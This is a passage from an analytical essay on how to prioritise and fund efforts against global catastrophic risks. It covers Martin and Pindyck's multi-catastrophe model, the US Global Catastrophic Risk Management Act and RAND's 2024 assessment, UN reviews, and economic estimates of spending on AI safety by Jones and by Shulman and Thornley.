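Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of:

(1 + the sum of their benefits B) ÷ (the product of their values of 1 + K)

Benefits add while costs multiply, so the cost of a long list of programmes eventually outgrows the benefit. (At η = 1 the difficulty disappears and the usual rule is correct, but economists generally put η between 2 and 5.)

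One of Martin and Pindyck's examples has three catastrophes and sets η at 2. People would give up half of their consumption to avert the first, which would cost a third, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. The second and third are identical. People would give up three-eighths to avert either of them at a cost of one-fifth, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25. The possible choices score as follows:

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
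|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| First only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 | 1.37 |
| First and second | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ 1.5625 | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one of the three, it should choose the first. But the best choice overall is to avert the other two and not the first, so someone who started with the best single programme and added to it would never reach the best combination.

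Ranking the programmes by B ÷ K would put them in the right order here, with 2.4 for the second and third and 2 for the first, but it would still mislead a funder who kept paying as long as benefits exceeded costs. In another of their examples, even the order is wrong. Averting one catastrophe has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.4, a ratio of 20. Averting the other has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 4, a ratio of 9. Yet averting only the first scores 6.4, and averting only the second scores 7.4. Averting both also scores 6.4.

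A priority list becomes useful again if funders can pay for part of a programme. Martin and Pindyck show that if cutting a risk in two stages costs the same as making the whole cut at once, society should rank catastrophes by a slightly different ratio, B ÷ log(1 + K), and fully avert those whose ratio is above a hurdle. Normally, at most one catastrophe, with a ratio equal to the hurdle, would get partial funding. The hurdle is 1 plus the total benefit of everything society averts, so it is always higher than the 1 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires.

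They also tried the original rule on seven real dangers, using figures they call speculative and largely illustrative. At η = 2, society should avert a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. People would give up 4.8% of consumption to avert the climate catastrophe, and averting it would cost 4%, so it passes the ordinary test. But in the rule's units its benefit is only about 1.2 times its cost, and once the five better programmes are chosen, it would need a ratio above 1.45 to be worth adding.

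At η = 4, the climate catastrophe joins the list while bioterrorism and storms drop out. In the model, the climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance each year and an average loss of 20% of consumption, whereas bioterrorism has a 4% chance and an average loss of 3%. A higher η puts more weight on rare, severe losses. A ranking of catastrophes can therefore change with η even if everyone agrees on the probabilities, the damage and the costs.

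The result matters much more for proposals to spend 1% or more of world income on several risks at once than for a small fund. When programmes are few and tiny compared with the economy, the usual rule is a good approximation, so a donor with $100 million can still compare ratios.

The model doesn't extend easily to extinction, which happens once and leaves no consumption. Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given share of the population as equivalent to losing at least five times that share of consumption. A disaster that killed 20% of people would therefore count as losing all consumption, making it as bad as extinction. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) examines deaths more closely and finds that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

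### Putting a value on halving the total risk

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by economists at a Taiwanese university, surveys earlier benefit-cost studies and adds its own model. One review in the survey found that ordinary disaster-prevention programmes had a median benefit-cost ratio of about 4 to 1. Jason Matheny concluded in a 2007 study that halving the risk of extinction from asteroids this century would be worth far more than it cost. Most of the studies considered a single danger, such as AI or a pandemic, a practice Martin and Pindyck warn against.

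The new model combines all the extinction risks that people wholly or partly cause, and estimates the effect of halving them from 2026 to 2125. For annual risks between about 0.07% and 1.5%, a range based on experts' guesses, humanity would survive an extra 35 to 49 years on average. That amounts to 296 billion to 412 billion years of life.

The gain is similar across this range because, when the annual risk is lower, halving it prevents fewer extinctions but each one prevented saves a longer future. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average. Halving the risk for a century raises the chance of surviving that century from 90.5% to 95.1%. Adding 4.6 percentage points to the chance of another 1,000 years is worth about 46 years, and fewer extinctions within the century add another 2 or 3. The gain never goes much above 50 years because the model returns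 the risk to its old level after 2125.

The money values are less reliable because the paper gives the benefit as both $1,315–1,831 trillion and $3,582–4,988 trillion. It values each extra year of survival at one year of world output, which it puts at about $114 trillion. The higher range fits this method better, since the lower one would imply an output of only about $37 trillion.

Both ranges also assume no discounting. With a discount rate above 0.0001% a year, some of the calculations produce a negative benefit, which makes no sense for a programme that only reduces the risk of extinction. The paper attributes this partly to how the model is cut off after 1.6 million years. It therefore can't show how much of the benefit would remain at the 3% or 5% rates that governments often use. It also doesn't estimate the cost of halving the risk, so it gives no ratio to compare with the 14 to 1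 for vitamins and minerals.

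## Catastrophic-risk assessments by the United States and the United Nations

80,000 Hours and the Copenhagen Consensus can only advise, while a government could also raise the money. But no government seems to have published a list that compares catastrophic risks by how much good extra effort would do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* argues that no government has even made a systematic effort to understand these risks. The World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens covers only infectious disease. The closest attempt at a broader list is a 2022 US law that ordered an assessment of catastrophic risks and plans for coping with them.

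### What the 2022 Act required

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 with support from both parties, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* (2024). It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) one year to send Congress a report on global catastrophic and existential risk. The Act requires a new report every ten years after that.

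Under the Act, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security), each report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also include such estimates for the most worrying individual threats, where feasible and credible. The report must list potential threats, even very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. But the Act doesn't require estimates of what any measure against these threats would cost or how far it would reduce them, so a report could meet every requirement without showing Congress where to spend additional money.

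The Act's definition of existential risk covers only human extinction, so it is narrower than Bostrom's. A worldwide tyranny that nothing could overthrow would count as a global catastrophic risk at most.

An earlier draft of the U.S. law would also have required the president to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and it sets aside no money for reducing the risks.

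### RAND's 2024 assessment

The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre run for it by RAND, a non-profit policy institute. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the result on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the Act's deadline for the first report.

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined the six kinds of threat that the Act gives as examples. They took the last, "emerging technologies", to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. They summarised published, unclassified research, so most of the figures come from earlier studies.

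For each hazard they considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. They thought that a count of deaths alone would miss a disaster that killed relatively few people but brought civil society to a halt. Their main findings were:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade | Evidence |
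|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemics | Natural ones becoming more likely | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens |
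| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Steady | Clear that eruptions happen, poor on when and where |
| Asteroids and comets | About once in 10 million years for one 3 km across | Steady or falling | Geological record and telescope observations |

Some of these figures depend heavily on their assumptions. The Global Priorities Project had earlier quoted a 10% chance of 6°C of warming, far higher than RAND's figure for a smaller rise. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier one assumed medium-high emissions and included all the warming that would eventually follow.

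Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing. Their summary gives no figure for the total, although the Act asked for one. They preferred to describe how each catastrophe might unfold and where someone could intervene, partly because the evidence is thin. AI is an entirely new danger and the most recent known supereruption was 26,000 years ago, so they doubted that even careful methods of questioning experts would produce reliable odds. They also thought a single scale would obscure more than it clarified. The estimate for supervolcanoes comes from geology, whereas any estimate for nuclear war is partly a guess about what leaders will decide.

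These are good reasons to distrust a precise ranking, but officials who divide a budget between dangers are comparing them even if no one writes down the odds. A rough range is enough for some decisions. If a programme to prevent nuclear war would be worth its cost at a 1% chance of war this century, officials can approve it without knowing whether the true figure is 5% or 50%. Willis and colleagues themselves warn that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the danger is improbable.

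They charted the hazards by how much of the world each could affect and how good the evidence about it is, rather than ranking them. The chart was meant to guide what kind of response each hazard gets. They advised governments to plan where the evidence is adequate, pay for research where more knowledge would help, and make adaptable plans where the uncertainty can't be resolved.

They also avoided deciding whose lives count. They presented Bostrom's argument for priority alongside the political scientist Joseph Nye's objection that such reasoning would impose a "dictatorship of future generations" on people alive now. They looked for measures both sides could accept, such as helping communities withstand ordinary disasters as well as extreme ones. That makes sense for a government whose citizens disagree about ethics, but the measures nearly everyone accepts may not be the ones that most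 reduce the risk of extinction.

### AI in the assessment and afterwards

Willis and colleagues thought AI could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. It might also destabilise governments and economies or leave people unable to control their own future. They said the likelihood of these outcomes depended on many things, including human decisions about the safety and use of AI systems.

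Their suggested measures include human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to undo changes to an AI system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. But they marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because it is so uncertain how an AI catastrophe might unfold. For a severe pandemic, by contrast, they recommended developing medicines faster. If they are right, money for AI risk has to go mostly to prevention, which strengthens the case for funding this work early.

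The overlap between AI and other dangers makes them harder to rank. If AI helps someone design a deadly virus, a ranker could count the deaths under AI, under pandemics or, by mistake, under both. Better protective equipment would reduce the harm however the deaths are counted, but a funder who looked only at the AI entry might never consider it.

The Act doesn't require another full report until December 2033, a long wait for a technology that changes this fast. A narrower report may fill some of the gap. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported on 16 October 2026 that the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government body, had held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control (people's ability to keep AI systems under control). There were no findings at that point.

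The Force also ordered work on mechanisms for reporting AI incidents, which could supply some of the data that RAND's researchers lacked. The report could help officials choose among those three areas, but it won't show how AI compares with nuclear war or supervolcanoes.

### The response plans

The Act also requires Homeland Security, working with FEMA, to add an annex to each of the main federal emergency plans with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several layers of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy with a conflict to help much. The strategy must also encourage people to make their own preparations instead of relying on government relief.

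According to the U.S. Code, FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year after the annex is added, and Homeland Security must report to Congress within a year after the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex itself, so neither of these deadlines begins until the annex is added.

It is unclear whether anyone has finished the annex. FEMA publishes a list of its plans and annexes but keeps some of the documents secret, so the annex could be finished but not public.

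FEMA's future is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) notes that President Trump has suggested dissolving the agency in its current form. Members of Congress have made proposals ranging from giving it cabinet rank to abolishing it. The agency was already busy, with 84 presidentially declared emergencies and major disasters in 2023. Under these conditions, it could easily postpone planning for a catastrophe that may never happen.

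Even a finished annex would do little to prevent a catastrophe. It might save many lives after a nuclear war or a volcanic winter, but it would be less useful against AI, for which RAND's researchers could not say what recovery would involve.

### Reviews for the United Nations

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a report by the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), examines which hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. It includes volcanic gases, deadly pandemics and nuclear winter. It also includes antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms, which the American Act does not name. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, paid for the literature review and survey behind the report.

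The same office and the International Science Council commissioned the 2025 review by Sundaram and Mani, two researchers at Cambridge. Sundaram and Mani point out that the criteria for choosing the examples in the American Act are unclear. They also found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of English-language academic papers on existential and global catastrophic risk, and authors in Africa for 1.1%. They knew of no institution in Asia or Africa that worked explicitly on the subject.

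Sundaram and Mani call their count crude, partly because much of the work appears outside journals. Even so, a UN list drawn from this literature would mostly reflect the concerns of researchers in a few rich countries. Someone in a country that imports most of its grain might rank the failure of world food supplies above dangers that get far more attention in Oxford or California.

Their history of the field suggests that a list could be organised by weakness instead of by hazard. Early researchers tended to follow a single chain of events, such as a nuclear war that starts firestorms, whose soot blocks sunlight and causes famine. More recent researchers pay greater attention to weaknesses that can turn many kinds of shock into a catastrophe. If food supply is one of those weaknesses, a way to grow food without much sunlight could save lives after a nuclear war, a supereruption or an asteroid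 impact. A list organised by hazard would divide that benefit among three entries and could make the work look less valuable than it is.

### The 2017 exercise and a UN office

The Global Priorities Project came closer to ranking solutions. Its 2017 report began with three workshops in Oxford and at Finland's foreign ministry in Helsinki, which produced more than 100 proposals. Over 50 researchers and policymakers then helped narrow these down to three. The report discusses each proposal's likely impact and how easy progress would be, which roughly correspond to 80,000 Hours' criteria of scale and solvability.

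One proposal was to develop rules for research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The project thought the lack of agreed norms might be holding back safe experiments. The technique could cool the planet quickly and cheaply, but if a layer of reflective particles were offsetting severe warming and people suddenly stopped replacing them, temperatures would rise rapidly. Better research might show how to avoid this.

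Another was to plan and rehearse internationally for severe engineered pandemics. Existing plans mostly dealt with modest outbreaks within one country. Such an exercise costs little compared with a vaccine programme and can reveal, before anyone is ill, which governments would close their borders or withhold supplies.

The third was to build international support for reducing existential risk. The suggestions included UN declarations, reports, training courses, political representation for future generations and a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. An office could keep staff working on the subject between crises, which neither a single report nor the American Act guarantees. Member states would still have to fund it, so the free-rider problem would remain. Declarations are easier to get. For example, the Pact for the Future, adopted at a UN summit in 2024, mentions existential risks.

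None of the three proposals dealt specifically with AI, although the project counted AI among the leading existential risks. It did recommend work on reflecting sunlight, even though it thought the most likely levels of warming were very unlikely to cause human extinction. The project was looking for things that diplomats could usefully do.

### Why danger alone doesn't set priorities

RAND's figures for natural hazards show how much the two kinds of ranking can differ. Over the Act's 30-year period, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2%, and that of an impact by an asteroid 3 km across is about 0.0003%. If both would do equal harm, the supereruption is the greater danger by a factor of almost 700. But Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, while they list experimental methods that could deflect an asteroid if astronomers spotted it early enough.

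Suppose, for illustration, that an extra $100 million would halve the danger from large asteroids. Spending the same sum on coping with a supereruption would do more good only if it reduced the expected harm from supereruptions by more than about 0.075%. RAND's tables list hazards and possible measures, but not how much the money would achieve in either case.

Public concern is an even less direct guide. Research on it can still help officials explain a risk or learn where voters would support spending. One example is RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, which covers the same dangers.

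None of these assessments has clearly moved money into prevention, either. Willis and colleagues recommended a larger, coordinated programme of federally funded research, but the Act provides no budget for one, and it is unclear whether any agency has paid for such research as a result. Congress could make the next assessment more useful by asking for the cost and likely effect of each measure, and by requiring the responsible agencies to say which measures they will fund.

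## Economic models of how much to spend on reducing AI risk

RAND's assessment gave governments no basis for setting a budget, but some economists have tried to provide one for AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones of Stanford calculates what share of national income people would want to spend on AI safety if they cared only about themselves. Others have since criticised and extended his work.

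### From a risk of death to a share of GDP

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which is what a government will pay to prevent one expected death. Economists mostly estimate it from how much money people accept to take small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, though that doesn't mean any of them would agree to die for that sum.

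Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wage differences like these, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of American GDP per person, which Jones rounds to 5%. Over ten years it would be nearly 12%.

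These sums are the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. The right amount to spend could be far lower, because the money might remove only part of the risk or none of it. Jones therefore needs a model of how spending affects the risk.

### The model

One representative person divides income between consumption, c, and spending on AI safety, x. At the end of a period that lasts T years, an AI catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to get the highest value of:

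u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the well-being that comes from consumption during the period, V is the well-being of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β discounts V because it comes later. Spending is at its best level when:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more.

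The same condition can be written in terms of s, the share of income that goes to AI safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = E × δ × v

E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones calculates a quick lower bound by assuming a risk of 1% and guessing that E is at least 0.01, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

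For the full calculation he needs a curve that relates spending to risk:

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αx))

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would remove a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses α based on ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and both φ and ξ are one half, so spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million because an average American who has 40 years left to live today will have 30 left when the danger comes. As in Martin and Pindyck's examples with η at 2, an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, which restrains very high spending.

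### The range of results

The baseline gives a best spending level of 15.8% of GDP a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
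| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain quantities. The starting risk varied between 0% and 2%, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and φ and ξ across nearly their whole possible range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and exactly zero in 33%. When he raised the maximum starting risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations in which the best level was zero fell to 13%.

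The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar reduces risk too little to be worth spending. In the model, this happens roughly when ξ × T × W is less than 1, where W is the amount people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. The baseline value is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. People should spend nothing if either ξ or φ alone is cut to a fifth of its baseline, which lowers the value to 0.6, or if the starting risk is 0.1%, which lowers it to 0.3.

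### A mismatch in the units

These percentages are too high by the paper's own valuation of a life, $7.5 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 to each person. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $75,000.

The cause seems to be that the March 2025 working paper uses inconsistent units. Its risk curve measures spending in units of ten years' GDP, while its value of life is in units of one year's consumption. The calculation therefore gives the person the benefit of ten years of safety work but counts only one year of the cost.

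Using ten-year units for both divides the value of life by ten, which reduces the best spending in the baseline to zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. A risk of 5% justifies spending about 8% of GDP a year, and a risk of 10% justifies 15.8%, the figure the paper gives for a risk of 1%.

The quick estimate of 1.8% has the same flaw. The formula gives total spending for the entire period as 1.8% of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 a person. For the United States, that totals $340 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $34 billion a year, just over 0.1% of GDP, which is still far above any estimate of current spending on AI safety.

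The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. That could be true if the risk is several times higher than his baseline. But his other assumptions would justify spending nothing at a 2% risk and 8% of GDP at a 5% risk, and few people could say with confidence which risk is closer to the truth.

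### The number nobody has measured

The answer depends just as heavily on how much risk each dollar removes, and even less is known about that. Jones has no data to narrow ξ and lets it vary from 0 to 0.99, which excludes almost nothing. His two estimates of E are 0.01, which he assumes for the quick calculation, and 0.275, which the baseline of the full model implies. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put question marks beside the 0.01 in his conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*.

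A reader without economics training noticed the same gap. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarised the paper on an effective altruism forum (an OOM is a factor of ten). The summary didn't mention what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar, so the reader asked.

The shape of the curve is also a guess. It makes the first dollar the most productive, so if the work needs a minimum effort to succeed, the curve would overstate what small budgets achieve, as the 80,000 Hours formula would.

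*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, finds that even at a 1% risk of AI catastrophe, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid it. The paper compares a risky future with one in which the spending guarantees a good outcome. Its estimate is therefore the value of a perfect solution, which is not available, and a partial solution would be worth less.

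### Shulman and Thornley's case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue for a specific programme and cover nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They leave distant generations out of the calculation because voters would reject the policies that including them could justify. If failing to bring future people into existence were an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut Social Security and medical care, or pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation.

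Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists to ask governments only for policies that pass standard cost-benefit analysis. Agencies already use this method, and the policies it supports seldom cost citizens much more than they would pay in their own interest. Shulman and Thornley believe such policies would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on longtermism. Governments could also fund a few measures that mainly benefit future generations, such as refuges, to the extent that present citizens wanted them.

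They rely mainly on Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of less than 9 billion. After allowing for people who would die of something else first, they put the average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

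Their programme would last ten years and has these main costs:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence, based on the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176 billion |
| A network to look for new pathogens in American waterways and wastewater | $122 billion |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

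The total is about $320 billion, and they allow $400 billion. They assume that the programme would cut the chance of a global catastrophe within the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The arithmetic then runs as follows:

- Each American's chance of death falls by 0.055 percentage points, because a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine.
- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
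- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programme's benefit exceeds its cost by about 60%. Roughly 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme would pass a cost-benefit test even if only they counted. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

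### How much of the case concerns AI

The arithmetic holds up, and most of the inputs are cautious, except the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining thousands of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is plausible, but it is an opinion. On their cautious assumptions, the programme must cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even.

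They have a better argument for spending on pandemics, one that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. Their pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year, so the measures would pay for themselves without preventing any larger catastrophe.

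AI has no such record, and it receives at most $10 billion of the programme, or 3%. Someone who accepted every step of the paper's argument would support a large biodefence budget and about $1 billion a year for AI. The paper doesn't show that AI safety should get more than that, let alone a percentage of GDP.

The two papers also disagree about how much spending it takes to reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that $40 billion removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, though their preferred assumption is $8 billion. In Jones's baseline, the United States would have to spend about $840 billion for the same reduction. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference between the projects, since pathogen sensors are more familiar than AI alignment. But a 20- to 100-fold disagreement is large enough to determine whether a programme is worth its cost.

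### Counting concern for strangers

Jones's person is selfish, but countries do give up some income to save foreigners' lives. A later extension of his model uses foreign aid to estimate how much they care. The person in this version divides income between consumption, aid that saves lives today, and AI safety. Existing aid budgets indicate how much weight people put on a stranger's life, and the model applies the same weight to the 8 billion people whom a lower extinction risk would protect. This raises the quick estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 4%. (Both figures inherit the mismatch in units. Over ten years they would be closer to 0.2% and 0.4% of consumption a year.)

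Aid is an imperfect measure of altruism, because governments also give it for diplomatic reasons and only some of it saves lives. The extension counts only life-saving aid, and its author thinks even the resulting estimate greatly understates how much people care about others. Recent aid cuts would lower the estimate, although they are an odd reason to conclude that extinction matters less.

The appeal to consistency can also weaken the case for spending on AI safety. One reader of Impatient_Longtermist's summary pointed out that GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers in the terms they already use and wasn't comparing causes.

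Another reply is that the $10 million and $5,000 figures measure different things. The first is what Americans will pay to save one of their own lives, while the second is what it costs to save a life elsewhere. A donor needs to compare the $5,000 with the cost of saving a life through risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley's programme would save at least 5 million lives worldwide, on average, for $400 billion. That is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 using their preferred estimate of the programme's effect. On these figures, an altruist who counts only people now alive should give to the health charities first, but a government that routinely pays millions to save one citizen should still fund the programme.

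### Whether a value for small risks fits extinction

The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's programme changes each American's risk by 5.5 in 10,000, which is not far above that. Jones applies the value to a risk of 1 in 100. Simply multiplying the two gives $100,000, which nobody who consumes $56,000 a year could pay within the year. His model accounts for this by making consumption more valuable as it shrinks.

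A harder question is whether extinction is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk but doubts that governments act on this valuation. Her test case is asteroids, which could also kill everyone and which no country can deflect for its own benefit alone.

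By her rough estimate, American work on planetary defence has halved the danger from asteroids, lowering the chance that one destroys the United States within ten years by about 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 lives on average. The work cost $3 billion at a generous estimate, so the government has acted as if an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's figure. Yet in a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults said the work should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it.

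Chevalier offers two explanations for her result. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may be unable to judge whether spending on a remote danger is adequate. If the second explanation is right, her result shows only that governments underspend, as Jones believes. Her evidence gives more reason to doubt that a government would adopt his percentages, or any proposal to commit a fixed share of national income, than to doubt his valuation.

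She also doubts that a model with one representative person can show what one country will do, because other countries could free ride on American safety research. If the United States slowed its AI development, some other countries might speed theirs up. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefit as an opportunity. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

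### Disputed estimates of the risk

Jones considers his 1% figure cautious. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Lashkari warns that such answers are prone to overconfidence and framing effects. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, who thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording produced implausibly large changes in researchers' answers.

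*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that Jones and others assume a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. If it had reasons to cooperate, the starting risk would be lower.

Shulman and Thornley respond to doubts about the numbers by arguing that a risk often needs only to exceed some low value to justify spending. This is less reassuring for their programme than it sounds, because on cautious assumptions the programme must reduce risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. That is a thirtieth of the risk they estimate for the decade, but if the true risk were a tenth as high, the programme would have to eliminate a third of it.

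The estimate could also be too low. Ord's 10% figure for AI risk assumes only a 50% chance of human-level AI within a hundred years, and the calculation spreads that risk evenly over ten decades. If human-level AI arrives this decade, much more of the risk should be assigned to this decade.

### Whether the field could absorb the money

One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, or more than $250 million for each of the roughly 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025. New researchers take years to train, and a funder in a hurry might pay for anything labelled AI safety. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* feared that spending $100 billion a year could be worse than spending nothing, since people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger. Jones's model does not allow for this, because its risk curve never rises with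 spending.

Money can be spent faster on computing power than on hiring. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% over an 18-month period of rapid progress. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. With a starting risk of 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

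These results depend on assumptions about the risks and the productivity of safety research, so they share the main weakness of Jones's model. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that a regulator can't promise both a limit on monthly risk and a deadline for development unless it knows the minimum productivity of safety research. The returns to safety research may also change quickly. Coefficient Giving says it was slow to act on its view that more capable AI was making technical safety work more valuable.

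Spending on safety is also hard to separate from AI development. Lashkari observes that most proposals to reduce the risk would affect how companies build AI, whereas Jones treats development as fixed and safety as a separate purchase. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* warns that companies' responses may offset outside work that is commercially useful to them. For example, a grant for research that a company would have paid for anyway may just free its money for something else. This concern is much weaker for work that reduces existential risk but has little commercial value.

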